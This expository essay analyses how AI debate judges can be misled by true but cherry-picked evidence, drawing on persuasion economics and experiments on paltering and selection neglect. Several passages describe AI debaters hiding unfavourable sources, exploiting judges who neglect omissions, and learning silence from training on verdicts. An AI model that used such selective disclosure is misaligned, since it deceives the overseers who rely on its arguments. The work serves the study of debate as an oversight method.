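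Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the prosecutor runs an investigation that always reveals the truth, the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants. But the prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. The best one for him always incriminates the guilty, and incriminates the innocent with probability 3/7, so 30 of the 70 innocent defendants get an incriminating result too. The judge knows that half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, and convicts all 60.

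The judge convicts 60 of the 100 defendants even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her reasoning is correct in each case, because an incriminating result does mean a 50% chance of guilt. Bayes' rule only requires that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor gains from it.

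The example resembles cherry-picking, but the order of events is different. The prosecutor commits to an investigation before he knows the result, the judge knows which investigation it is, and the prosecutor must by law report whatever he finds. A debater that cherry-picks sees its search results before it decides which ones to show. To be like the prosecutor, it would have to announce which sources it was going to search and then report everything it found there.

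The thermostat debater searched only where it was likely to find favorable material. This resembles designing a convenient investigation, except that the debater privately chose where to search. It then cherry-picked by leaving out the tenants' letters.

The ability to hide results does not by itself give a cherry-picker an advantage. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the sender conceal results doesn't change the outcome in their model, provided that the receiver knows which experiment the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender reports. The receiver can then treat a missing result as a bad one, by the same reasoning as in unravelling. Their real examples of commitment include clinical trials whose designers must enter them in a public registry before enrolling patients. A judge who knows that a trial took place can ask for its results, but a debater's private searches leave no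 such record unless the protocol requires one.

Whether a persuader needs to commit in advance also depends on the question. Titova and Zhang consider a sender who already knows the facts and then chooses among true statements about them. In that position, the prosecutor would prove guilt whenever he could, and a judge who knew he had the facts would acquit whenever he didn't, so he would be back to 30 convictions in 100. He got 60 only because his investigation incriminated some innocent people at random, and a prosecutor choosing his statements afterwards can't reproduce that.

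Saying "at least grade 2" wins the car sellers as many sales as any plan they could have committed to beforehand. Titova and Zhang show that when there are two possible actions and the facts vary finely enough, a sender who chooses among verifiable statements after learning the facts can generally do as well as one who committed in advance. Many debates would fit that description, since the facts behind a scientific or policy question can vary in many small ways, while the judge picks one of two answers. The result assumes that the judge knows the sender is fully informed, but a debater working from the web often isn't.

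Escudé examines a sender who chooses in private what to find out. As long as she can prove something more favourable than what the receiver already believes, the receiver ends up learning everything she discovered. She can still influence him by choosing what not to discover, much like the debater that never opens the billing records. But she can prove things about her overall conclusion, such as how likely the claim is given all she has learned. A debater can't do that by presenting five authentic studies, so it has more to gain from hiding results than she does.

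### Extra experiments in private

A persuader may commit to one test in public and run others privately. Drug companies have to register some trials in advance, but they can run more after a drug is approved, and they sometimes conceal the results or delay releasing them. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) give the example of Merck, which delayed releasing data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems.

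Dai and colleagues model a sender who publicly commits to an initial experiment, the result of which everyone sees. The sender then learns how many more experiments it can run, runs them in private, and shows the receiver whichever results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many the sender could run. They ask whether this sender can do as well as one who could promise to run no more experiments and hide nothing.

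One of their examples can be adapted to a hospital ordering a drug. The hospital orders nothing if it thinks the chance that the drug works is below 1/3, two crates if the chance is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three crates if it is higher. Suppose that after the public trial the hospital puts the chance at 1/2, so it orders two crates. The company could then run a decisive trial in private and publish it only if the drug works. If the hospital doesn't treat silence as evidence, it would order three crates when the drug works and still order two when it doesn't.

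Dai and colleagues call a belief non-credible if the sender could gain in this way by revealing more. In the example, every belief strictly between 0 and 2/3 is non-credible. A belief of 3/4 is credible because the hospital already orders the maximum, and a belief of 0 is credible because no further evidence could change it. When its belief is non-credible, the hospital has reason to suspect that the company is hiding a bad result, and the company can't easily show that it ran nothing else.

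Their main theorem covers cases where the sender always wants the receiver to take a higher action and the receiver finds higher actions more attractive in better states. If the sender's best public experiment leads only to credible beliefs, the sender can get its full commitment payoff in some equilibrium, whatever the receiver thinks about the sender's capacity for further experiments. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone.) If the best experiment leads to even one non-credible belief, then for some range of the receiver's views about that capacity, the sender falls short of that payoff by at least a fixed amount in every equilibrium.

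The proof compares companies with different capacities, meaning the number of experiments they can run. A company that can run one more experiment than another can copy everything the other does, then use the spare experiment to settle the question and publish the result only if it helps. As long as non-credible beliefs keep arising, each extra experiment is worth at least some minimum amount. If the company could have any of a large number of capacities, these gains add up to more than the largest possible order, which is impossible. So the company can't be getting its full commitment payoff.

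This result depends on the receiver's uncertainty about the sender's capacity. If the hospital knows that the company can run exactly four more trials, the company can run four uninformative ones and publish them all, which proves that it is hiding nothing. A debater known to have 30 studies could do the same by showing all 30. Dai and colleagues also prove that if the receiver is almost certain of the sender's capacity, the sender can come close to its full payoff in some equilibrium. If every capacity, however large, is possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals the truth at the outset, because the receiver assumes the worst about anything less than proof.

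The power to hide bad results hurts the party that has it, because a receiver who suspects selection also discounts evidence from a sender who hasn't selected anything. This is also why the honest debater ended up at 50.3%.

The prosecutor doesn't have this problem. His investigation leaves the judge either certain of innocence, in which case nothing could help the prosecutor, or 50% sure of guilt, in which case he already has his conviction. Both beliefs are credible, so he can keep his 60 convictions in some equilibrium even if the judge suspects him of running private investigations. A debate judge who picks one of two answers is in a similar position, so the theorem gives no reason to think that private searches would make a debater less credible to such a judge.

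Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, reach a more favourable result for the sender, even though the sender runs every experiment in private and the receiver doesn't know how many the sender could run. They show that the sender can still get the full commitment payoff if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has some response that punishes unexpected disclosures. Such a response always exists when the sender's preferences depend only on the receiver's action, as a debater's do.

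Arieli and Stewart's main result differs from Dai and colleagues' partly because it lets the receiver disregard an unexpected document even if the document proves the point. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to accept proof. When Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement, the condition they need becomes equivalent to credibility for senders of this kind.

Their first example shows how much a strategic receiver has to know. A product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a customer will adopt it if it is at least 75% likely to be good. The seller can run a random number of tests. Suppose that after each test the seller has an even chance of being able to run another, so it runs two on average. A good product always passes, and a bad one passes 20% of the time. The seller repeats the test as often as it can and shows the customer a single pass if it gets one.

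A pass taken at face value means an 83% chance that the product is good. But the customer knows how the number of tests varies and works out that a seller with a bad product will be able to show a pass one time in three. The customer therefore lowers the 83% to exactly 75% and adopts the product. The seller makes a sale two times in three, as often as if it could have committed to the best public test.

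The discount is right only if the customer is right about the number of tests. If the seller always runs ten, a bad product passes at least once 89% of the time, so a pass means only a 53% chance that the product is good. The customer still puts that chance at 75%. An AI debater that can search thousands of documents in the time a judge takes to read one could easily cause the same error, even if the judge knows about the selection and tries to correct for it.

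## How people respond to true but selected facts

The strategic judge assumes that an interested party chose the evidence. People may fail to allow for this, either because the missing facts don't occur to them or because they can't work out how much difference those facts should make. Experiments on negotiation measure how often a true but evasive answer misleads someone with money at stake, and experiments on inference help explain why such answers mislead.

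### A truthful answer to a different question

Rogers and colleagues first tested whether people can tell paltering from lying and omission. They gave 100 online participants definitions of all three and asked them to classify nine deceptive acts. Participants got 7.9 right on average and recognised paltering about as well as the other two.

The researchers then asked 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School about their own habits:

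| | Paltering | Omission | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it in some or most negotiations | 52% | 57% | 21% |
| Think they are being honest when they do | 32% | 23% | 5% |
| Do it to get a better deal | 88% | 91% | 84% |

In an earlier survey of 65 executives, which Rogers and colleagues reported in a 2014 working paper, 80% considered their paltering honest. The questions in that survey covered only paltering and didn't call it misleading. In the later survey, executives were asked how often they "mislead their counterpart" in each way. This difference probably explains much of the drop to 32%.

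People also seem more willing to mislead when they can do it with true statements. In one experiment, 550 participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Admitting this gave them a 30% chance of a $1 bonus. Half could instead claim that the car had never had problems, for an 80% chance. The other half could say that it drives smoothly and had started last week at −5°F, for a 60% chance. Although the lie gave a better chance of the bonus, 55% of the first group lied, while 71% of the second group gave the true but misleading answer. This reluctance to lie may not carry over to AI debaters, since the models that Jones and colleagues authorised to lie made false statements in nearly every conversation where they defended a wrong answer.

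In the most informative experiment for our purposes, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating face to face with a buyer trained by the researchers. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and over $60 million for commercial development. The buyer ran a firm that built housing but secretly planned a commercial development. The researchers prompted each seller to ask whether the buyer would use the land commercially. Depending on the condition, the buyer admitted the plan, claimed the land was for housing, or replied, "We have only ever developed residential property before."

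| | Truth | Palter | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Average lowest price they would accept | $53.6m | $46.5m | $45.2m |
| Buyer's honesty once the plan came out (7 = very honest) | 5.99 | 2.98 | 2.32 |
| Drop in willingness to negotiate with the buyer again (7-point scale) | 0.26 | 2.11 | 2.12 |

Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, worked almost as well as lying. The deal price was halfway between the buyer's and seller's figures, and the buyer always wrote down $60 million. Paltering lowered the price of the land by about $3.6 million compared with telling the truth.

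The palter didn't answer the question. By the logic of unravelling, a seller should have wondered why a buyer who planned to build housing wouldn't say so. Very few sellers seem to have reasoned this way, and before sellers learned of the buyer's plan, they trusted the palterer about as much as the honest buyer.

Paltering was less profitable when both sides were ordinary participants. Rogers and colleagues told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly, then analysed 98 pairs who negotiated over similar land by online chat. Among pairs that reached a deal, buyers told to palter made $1.6 million (16%) more. But 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% in the honest group. When failed negotiations were included, average profits were almost identical, at $10.6 million and $10.5 million.

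Negotiations failed for only seven pairs in one group and one in the other. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared buyers by what they had said rather than by their instructions, though that comparison is also flawed, because buyers who ignored their instructions may differ from those who followed them. Even if the difference is real, a paltering debater wouldn't face this risk, because a debate judge who must choose one of two answers can't walk away.

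### How people judge a palterer they have caught

After the face-to-face negotiations, each seller opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's plan. Sellers then rated palterers as far less honest than buyers who had answered honestly, and they lost as much interest in dealing again with palterers as with liars. An online version with 155 participants had similar results. On a 7-point scale, they rated their trust in the buyer at 3.54 after an honest answer, 2.54 after a palter and 2.18 after a lie.

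In both experiments the liar scored slightly worse than the palterer on honesty or trust, but neither difference was statistically significant. With roughly 27 people per condition in the first experiment and 52 in the second, the studies could easily have missed a modest difference. The data support the claim that people punish paltering severely once they know about it, but don't establish that they punish it as severely as lying.

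Palterers judge themselves more kindly than their counterparts judge them. In the online chats, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty 5.0 out of 7 on average, while the sellers rated it 2.8. In another experiment, people who imagined paltering about a car rated themselves as less ethical when the buyer had asked directly about the engine (2.74 out of 7) than when the buyer had asked only about dents (3.41).

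Rogers and colleagues reported in a 2014 working paper that outside observers judged paltering much more mildly than its targets did. According to the Harvard Gazette's account of the paper, observers often judge palterers less harshly than outright liars, and palterers often get away with it because the other side struggles to find enough of the missing facts.

### Whether the data-falsification findings affect this research

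Francesca Gino is one of the five researchers behind *Artful Paltering*. Data Colada, a blog on research methods run by three behavioural scientists, reported evidence of fraud in four studies from papers she co-authored, and says those papers have since been retracted. Gino denies falsifying data. *Artful Paltering* is not one of the four papers, but the bloggers wrote that they believed many more of her papers contained fake data, "perhaps dozens".

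The most specific information about this paper comes from *Living #49* by Many Co-Authors, a project that asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors about the data in their joint work. Three of her four co-authors on the paper said she was involved in collecting data only for the survey of 184 executives, not for the experiments or the classification test. The fourth, Zeckhauser, said he didn't know. Rogers said he still had the survey data and had posted it online. Many Co-Authors publishes these answers as submitted, without vetting them.

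There is no known finding of falsification in this paper, and most of Gino's co-authors say she didn't collect the data for the negotiation experiments. The survey deserves more caution, but it concerns how often executives palter. The evidence on whether people see through paltering comes from the experiments.

### Averaging the numbers on the screen

The landowners had to interpret an ambiguous reply, so its wording might have misled them as much as what it left out. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) avoided this problem by using numbers as evidence. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on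 the same side of 100 as that guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before they started.

In one task, the first number was 150, so nearly everyone would have guessed "above". The computer then showed 110, 150 and 110, and withheld 50 and 90. The four visible numbers average 130. But a participant who remembers that there are six can work out that the two missing numbers must be below 100, where the possible values average 70. The best estimate is therefore

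(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The median estimate among the 74 people in this condition was 120. In a control group of 38, the computer also showed the missing numbers in rough form, as 70 for anything below 100 and 130 for anything above. The others could have worked out this information themselves, but the control group's median estimate was 110.

Enke measures neglect with a number χ (chi), which is 0 for someone who corrects fully for the missing numbers and 1 for someone who averages the visible ones:

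estimate = (1 − χ) × corrected estimate + χ × average of visible numbers

In this task, an estimate of 120 gives χ = 0.5. Across all eight tasks, neglect was 0.4 to 0.6 higher than in the control group, depending on the statistical method.

When Enke estimated χ separately for each person, 60% of people fell at 0 or 1, so the typical person doesn't make half of the correction. Only about half of the participants answered consistently enough to be classified reliably, but 87% of those either corrected fully or ignored the missing numbers altogether. The less consistent participants also neglected selection, by amounts that varied from task to task.

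Most participants could do the necessary arithmetic. When Enke asked directly for the average of ten numbers drawn from above 100, or from below it, almost 80% answered correctly. He argues that participants often didn't think of the missing numbers, and several variations of the experiment support this.

In one variation, the computer chose which numbers to show at random, so there was no bias to correct. Participants saw four of eight numbers and should have assumed that the other four averaged 100. About as many people as before averaged only the numbers they could see. In another variation, Enke made the visible numbers more awkward to average, while every missing number was 70. Neglect rose by 0.2 to 0.3, even though correcting for the missing numbers was no harder. People seem less likely to consider missing evidence when they are busy with the evidence in front of them.

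Participants did better when Enke added an on-screen hint to "also pay attention to those randomly drawn balls" that the computer didn't show them. Median neglect was 0.1 with the hint and 0.5 without it, while average neglect was 0.3 with it and 0.5 without. So the hint worked for many people but left others as far off as before.

Another group got feedback before the main tasks but showed as much neglect as people without practice. They had completed six practice tasks and learned the true average and their potential earnings after each pair. One possible reason feedback didn't help is that an estimate's accuracy depends on luck as well as method. In the first of the eight main tasks, the two missing numbers were both 50, so even a perfect correction gave 103 when the true average was 97. A person who misses by 20 may well blame bad luck rather than their method.

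In an earlier version of the experiment, participants saw two other people's estimates from the same task and could then revise their own. They mostly kept their first answers. Those two people had received the same selected numbers, so their estimates added no new facts. But a very different estimate could still have prompted a participant to check their own for mistakes.

Enke deliberately made the problem easy. Participants knew how many numbers there were and exactly how the computer chose which to show. A debate judge usually knows neither, which should make selection neglect worse. But the computer wasn't trying to mislead anyone, and people may be more careful with a person or model that is arguing to win.

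### Silence from someone with a motive

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how people react to a sender who does have a motive. One player had private information and could reveal it to another player or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least until they got repeated feedback.

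Sellers can gain from hiding poor quality even when buyers are somewhat sceptical of silence. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and sellers reveal it only if it is 3 or more. The unrevealed products then have an average quality of 1.5. A buyer who assumes 2.5 is sceptical, since the average for all products is 3, but not sceptical enough. A seller whose product is a 2 does better by staying silent. If buyers assumed 1.5, this seller would prefer to reveal the 2, and unravelling could continue.

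The senders in the experiment seemed to understand this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. An AI debater wouldn't need such expectations, because if judges regularly fail to penalise silence on some point, training on their verdicts would reward silence there.

A difference between the two experiments may explain why the role of feedback seems to contradict Enke's result. When a sender visibly declines to disclose something and it turns out to be bad, the receiver can learn to treat silence as a bad sign. Enke's participants had to notice which numbers were missing and then correct an average. Judging cherry-picked evidence is more like Enke's task, because a judge who sees five authentic studies doesn't see anyone refusing to show a sixth. The judge also may never learn the right answer, since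 debate is meant for questions that the judge can't answer alone.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, as in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, the interested party handled selection better than the person who judged the result.

### A true story about a rare death

Outside the laboratory, selected facts can do more harm than false ones because more people see them. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) studied 13,206 links about vaccines that circulated on Facebook in the United States. They used experiments to estimate how stories affected people's intention to get a covid vaccine, and combined the results with data on how many users had seen each link.

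Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more damage per view. But relatively few people saw them, and the researchers estimated that unflagged stories which encouraged scepticism about vaccines had 46 times as much effect in total. Some of Facebook's most viewed stories were about rare deaths after vaccination, including a *Chicago Tribune* report about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his injection. A reader of that story learns about one death but not about the millions of people who had the injection and were fine, so the denominator is missing, as it was for the "120 households" in the thermostat example.

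The estimate calls for some caution because it concerns predicted intentions, not actual vaccinations, and some stories may be unflagged only because nobody checked them. It also doesn't imply that anyone set out to mislead. A newspaper can accurately report an unusual death, and Facebook users can then share that story far more widely than one about an uneventful vaccination. Still, fact-checking on Facebook is a little like checking quotations in a debate, since both can catch false statements but miss true ones that cause most of the harm.

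### What this suggests about a judge who learns of an omission

In these experiments, people's average response fell between those of the naive and the strategic judge, mostly because some people responded like one and some like the other. After five favourable studies from a pool of 30, the naive judge was 97% confident in the drug and the strategic judge 50.3%. If half of all judges were of each kind, their average confidence would be about 74%, which is far from the confidence of either kind. A debater facing a single judge would have a good chance of getting one who doesn't discount the selection at all.

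None of these experiments tested people who learn of an omission halfway through a debate, so the rest is inference. A general warning that the debaters chose their evidence would probably help only some judges, as Enke's hint did. An honest opponent should do better by showing the judge the missing evidence, even in summary, since 80% of Enke's control group corrected fully after seeing only rough versions of the missing numbers. Simply insisting that the other side's conclusion is wrong would probably achieve less, because people rarely revised their estimates after seeing that others disagreed.

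The judge may also start to distrust the debater. In the study by Rogers and colleagues, sellers reacted strongly when they discovered a palter, and a judge who reacted like that might discount everything the dishonest debater had said. Selection would then be much riskier than it appears in experiments where nobody exposes it.

The reaction may be weaker in a debate. The sellers learned the truth from the experimenters, who had no stake in the negotiation, and they could be sure that the buyer had known it all along. In a debate, the accusation comes from an opponent who wants to win, and the accused debater can reply that it hadn't found the document or had no room for it. A judge who hears about the omission before reaching a verdict has also lost nothing yet, and may react more like the lenient outside observers than like a seller who has already agreed to a bad price.

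A strong reaction to omissions could also hurt an honest debater, who has to leave out nearly everything too. If judges punish every omission they hear about, a dishonest opponent can easily attack an honest case by truthfully pointing to facts it didn't mention. The penalty helps judges decide correctly only if they can tell which omitted facts would change the answer.

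## When an opponent with the same evidence restores the truth

An opponent doesn't have to explain selection to the judge if it can show the missing items. Take the pool of 30 studies again, with 10 favourable to the drug and 20 unfavourable. The debater arguing for the drug shows the 10 favourable ones, and a naive judge puts the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favour. The opponent has the same 30 studies and shows the other 20. The naive judge keeps multiplying the odds and ends at 1,024 to 1 against, which is what the whole pool supports. The judge doesn't have to consider anyone's motives or guess how many studies exist to reach this result.

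*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If the judge is sophisticated and well informed, competition may be unnecessary, since the judge can draw the right conclusion from what a party leaves out. If the judge lacks either quality, competition generally isn't enough, except when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, which is the case that matters for debate.

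Suppose two opposed parties have all the evidence and can prove that each item is genuine, but the judge is about to give a verdict that the full evidence doesn't support. The party that would gain from the correct verdict can then show everything and change the judge's mind. A wrong verdict therefore can't last, whatever the other party does. The judge doesn't have to be suspicious, but must weigh correctly what both sides have shown. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, state more generally that all the facts come out if, whatever they are, some party wants them known.

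An opponent also solves the problem of the car sellers who all truthfully said "at least grade 2". A rival dealer who wants the buyer to walk away will prove that a grade 4 car is a grade 4. The buyer then refuses all the cars she would have regretted buying, and the seller of a grade 8 car can still prove its grade if the rival disputes it.

### When the parties can prove only part of what they know

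Real debaters can rarely prove everything they know. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied informed speakers who take turns and can prove only some claims. They looked for rules that lead a judge to the full truth even if the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. If the judge knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, such rules require "surprisingly little provability."

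Suppose the judge accepts a debater's claim unless the opponent disproves it. In the thermostat example, a debater claims that at least 200 of the 400 homes saved money. The opponent might be unable to prove that the true number is 120, but to disprove the claim it only has to show bills from 201 homes where costs rose.

This is close to the assumption behind AI debate that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But the rule works only if there is evidence to refute every false claim and the opponent has that evidence.

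### Two selective searches can cancel out

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a civil trial in which each litigant pays to produce statistical evidence and shows the jury a selection of it. The jury starts with biased beliefs and treats the evidence it sees as a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

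In a simplified version, a drug is useless, so that a third of all tests come out favourable, and each side runs 30 tests of its own. One side shows its 10 favourable results and the other shows its 20 unfavourable ones. The jury sees 30 results, a third of them favourable, the same share as in an honest random sample.

The two selections cancel out here because both sides searched equally hard. If the drug's defender runs 60 tests to its opponent's 30, the jury sees 20 results on each side and can't decide. If the defender runs 90, it can show 30 favourable results against 20, and a naive judge puts the odds at 1,024 to 1 that a useless drug works. A debater with the wrong answer can do something similar in a large literature if it searches far more thoroughly than its opponent.

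### What each side is able to show

Gentzkow and Kamenica ask when competition can backfire. In their model, the parties publicly choose which tests to run and can't hide the results, so they can keep the public ignorant only by not testing.

Their opening example has two drug companies. Each drug works well for 20% of patients, independently of the other drug. Half of the patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working for them. Each company can say nothing or let patients find out whether its own drug works for them. The table gives the share of patients who buy from company 1, then company 2.

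| | Company 2 says nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 says nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

If only company 1 reveals, it sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works. Of the other patients, those who always buy something go to company 2, which gets 40%. Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal and sell more.

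If each company can also test its rival's drug, each wants to expose the other, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. This suggests that an opponent in a debate needs to be able to investigate the answer it is attacking, as well as have evidence about its own.

Gentzkow and Kamenica call the general condition Blackwell-connectedness. It requires that, whatever the others reveal, each party can add exactly enough to produce any more informative result that all of them could produce together. Competition then never reveals less than collusion would, whatever the parties want, but without the condition it reveals less under some preferences. The condition fails when one party has exclusive access to some evidence or when each party can contribute only a fixed number of test results.

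The comparison with collusion isn't very relevant to a zero-sum debate, because the two sides' rewards always add up to the same amount. Access to evidence still matters, though. The losing side has nothing to lose from further evidence, but it can reverse the verdict only if it can supply that evidence.

They also warn that when parties speak in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking further revelations. This seems less of a worry in debate, because the silence lasts only if both sides prefer it, and in a zero-sum game one of them always has a reason to break it.

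### Which conditions an open-world debate meets

The favourable results rely on some mix of five conditions: both sides have the decisive evidence, searching for it takes little effort, the two sides' interests truly conflict, they can prove that items are genuine, and the judge can take in everything they show. Debates about a short story come close to meeting the first four. Both debaters have the full text, and software checks their quotations.

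A zero-sum debate satisfies the condition on interests by design. But this guarantees only that one of the debaters wants to show evidence that bears on which of the two answers wins. If both answers are wrong, there may be no debater who wants the truth known. Suppose heating bills in a town rose because the supplier changed its tariff, while one debater blames a cold winter and the other blames badly fitted windows. Neither gains by showing the judge the tariff change. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning one true answer and one false one, but someone with a real question can't be sure that either answer is true.

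Verification is weaker on the open web, where a real study can still be careless. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) examines sources whose reports are only partly verifiable. It finds that competition can restrain one source while pushing the other into costly misreporting. In a debate, a strong trial cited by the honest side could similarly drive its opponent to dubious sources that the judge can't assess.

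A judge who can read only ten items won't see all 30 studies, even if both debaters have them. In an open-world debate, there can be a problem even if the judge can read everything, because a debater may not have the relevant evidence or may not find it.

### When the honest side may not find the decisive item

Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working. If it is useless, one large trial proves this, and if it works, no such trial exists. Either way, the debater arguing for the drug shows five favourable studies. If the large trial exists, the opponent finds it with probability p and shows it.

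After seeing the five studies, a naive judge is 97% sure that the drug works and changes its mind only if it sees the trial. When the drug is useless, the judge is therefore wrong with probability 1 − p. The judge is always right when the drug works, so the overall error rate is (1 − p)/2.

A strategic judge knows that the five studies would have turned up in any case and ignores them. But this judge does learn something when the opponent fails to produce a trial. That always happens if the drug works, and happens with probability 1 − p if it doesn't. The chance that the drug is useless therefore falls from 1/2 to

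(1 − p) / (2 − p)

| Chance p that the opponent finds the trial | Wrong verdicts when the drug is useless | Wrong verdicts overall | Chance that the drug is useless if the opponent shows no trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 37.5% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 75% | 25% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both judges give the same verdicts, because the strategic judge also thinks the drug is more likely than not to work when no trial appears. But the strategic judge knows better how often those verdicts are wrong. When p is 50%, the naive judge is 97% sure but should be 67% sure.

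Suspicion does change verdicts when most of the claims that reach the judge are false. Suppose 80% of the drugs are useless and p is still 50%. The naive judge is wrong 40% of the time. The strategic judge realizes that a drug is still more likely to be useless even after silence, so she rejects every drug and is wrong only about the 20% that work. But rejecting every drug makes sense here only because p is below 75%, and a judge from outside the field may not know p.

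In an open-world debate, p could be low because the trial is behind a paywall or missing from the search index, or because the opponent doesn't know the specialist term for it. Several decisive sources help if the opponent can miss one and still find another. If there are three such trials and the opponent finds each independently half the time, it misses all of them only 12.5% of the time. If all three are behind the same paywall, it may well miss all of them half the time, as if there were only one.

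Training usually pits a model against a copy of itself, which has a mixed effect on p. The copies probably try similar searches and trust similar sources, so each has a good chance of finding whatever the other finds and hides. This helps against deliberate omission, but neither copy will expose a source that both overlook. If the energy supplier's billing records aren't online, the copies could argue at length about the tenants' newsletter and the manufacturer's survey, and the judge might mistake that length for thoroughness. By Milgrom and Roberts's argument, the judge learns what the parties know between them, but in this case that isn't enough to answer the question.

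How hard the honest debater looks for evidence also matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a 1999 result by Dewatripont and Tirole about cases where gathering information takes effort that an employer can't observe. In these cases, hiring two advocates with opposite aims gets the employer either more information or cheaper information than hiring one unbiased investigator.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), however, find in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that a decision maker may do better by asking just one biased expert, even when another with the opposite bias is available. Their experts must spend effort to acquire information and can then hide it, and each has less reason to search when the other searches more. This result on search effort assumes that an expert's reward rises linearly with the decision maker's belief. That assumption would fit a debater rewarded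 by the judge's stated confidence, but not one rewarded only for winning.

### Proving that no other study exists

A debater can prove that a study exists by showing it, but can't prove that no contrary study exists or that it looked and found nothing. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) includes this limit in its model, where "being uninformed is not verifiable".

A judge's suspicion of cherry-picking can hurt an honest debater. If only five studies of a drug exist and all are favourable, the judge may still discount them as a selection from a larger pool, and no document can prove that no sixth study exists.

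A dishonest debater can unintentionally support an honest opponent's case by failing to produce an unfavourable study. The dishonest debater would benefit from citing one, so its failure is evidence that none exists. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the dishonest debater was to find such a study, so the honest debater's case is convincing only to the extent that its opponent searched thoroughly.

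A dishonest opponent that finds nothing can still say that contrary studies probably exist somewhere. The judge could stop this tactic by ignoring any evidence that nobody produces. That rule would also penalise an honest debater who knows that the energy supplier has billing records for all 400 homes but can't obtain them. A better rule might give no weight to a vague claim that more evidence exists, and some weight to a specific source whose existence the judge can confirm, although the judge still wouldn't know what the billing records show.

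### When a second side makes the first disclose less

In the cases so far, an opponent at worst failed to help, but in the 2026 model of Kartik and colleagues, adding one can do harm. Two parties may each hold independent evidence, which they can hide but not falsify, and each wants to move the judge's belief in its own direction. If disclosure is free, each party shows what it would have shown alone, and the judge gains from hearing both. If disclosure is costly, each shows less when the other shows more.

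In their example, two answers are equally likely and each party has an 80% chance of holding evidence. The evidence is conclusive 30% of the time, and otherwise has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. A party that shows its evidence loses 0.36 points, on a scale where moving the judge's confidence in an answer from 0% to 100% is worth 1 point.

A party with moderately favourable evidence and no opponent can bring the judge's belief to 70% by showing that evidence. Disclosure reduces its payoff by 0.36, which leaves 0.70 − 0.36 = 0.34. If the party stays silent, the judge suspects that it is hiding something and the belief drops to 31%, for a payoff of 0.31, so the party does slightly better by disclosing.

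If the party faces an opponent who also discloses moderately favourable evidence, the opponent will often have nothing to show, and its silence will count in the party's favour. The party can now expect the judge to end up at 38% on average if it says nothing, so it withholds its moderately favourable evidence. The opponent reasons the same way, and both end up showing only conclusive evidence. The judge sees no evidence 76% of the time, up from 60% with only one party, and its average squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19.

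That loss is tiny compared with the error of 0.25 when nobody presents evidence. But it occurs even though the two parties want opposite things, which many people would expect to guarantee more disclosure. AI debaters don't pay lawyers to prepare documents, but each item they show takes up space that another could have filled. The effect reverses if hiding evidence, rather than showing it, has a drawback, such as a penalty for omissions. Each side then discloses more when the other does.

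Separate evidence causes trouble even when disclosure costs nothing. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies senders who each see only their own part of the facts. In one example, two sellers each know the quality of their own product but not of the other's. The buyer gains from a good product, loses as much from a bad one, and can buy neither. Each seller publicly commits to a way of reporting on its product.

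Suppose each product independently has a 30% chance of being good, and the buyer tosses a coin if both look equally good. If both sellers report truthfully, each makes a sale 25.5% of the time. But one seller can copy the prosecutor who incriminated some innocent defendants, by reporting "good" for every good product and for three in seven bad ones, so that its good reports are right half the time. The buyer is then just willing to buy on such a report whenever the other product is bad, and the seller's sales rise to 42%. The rival can't expose the bad products because it knows nothing about them.

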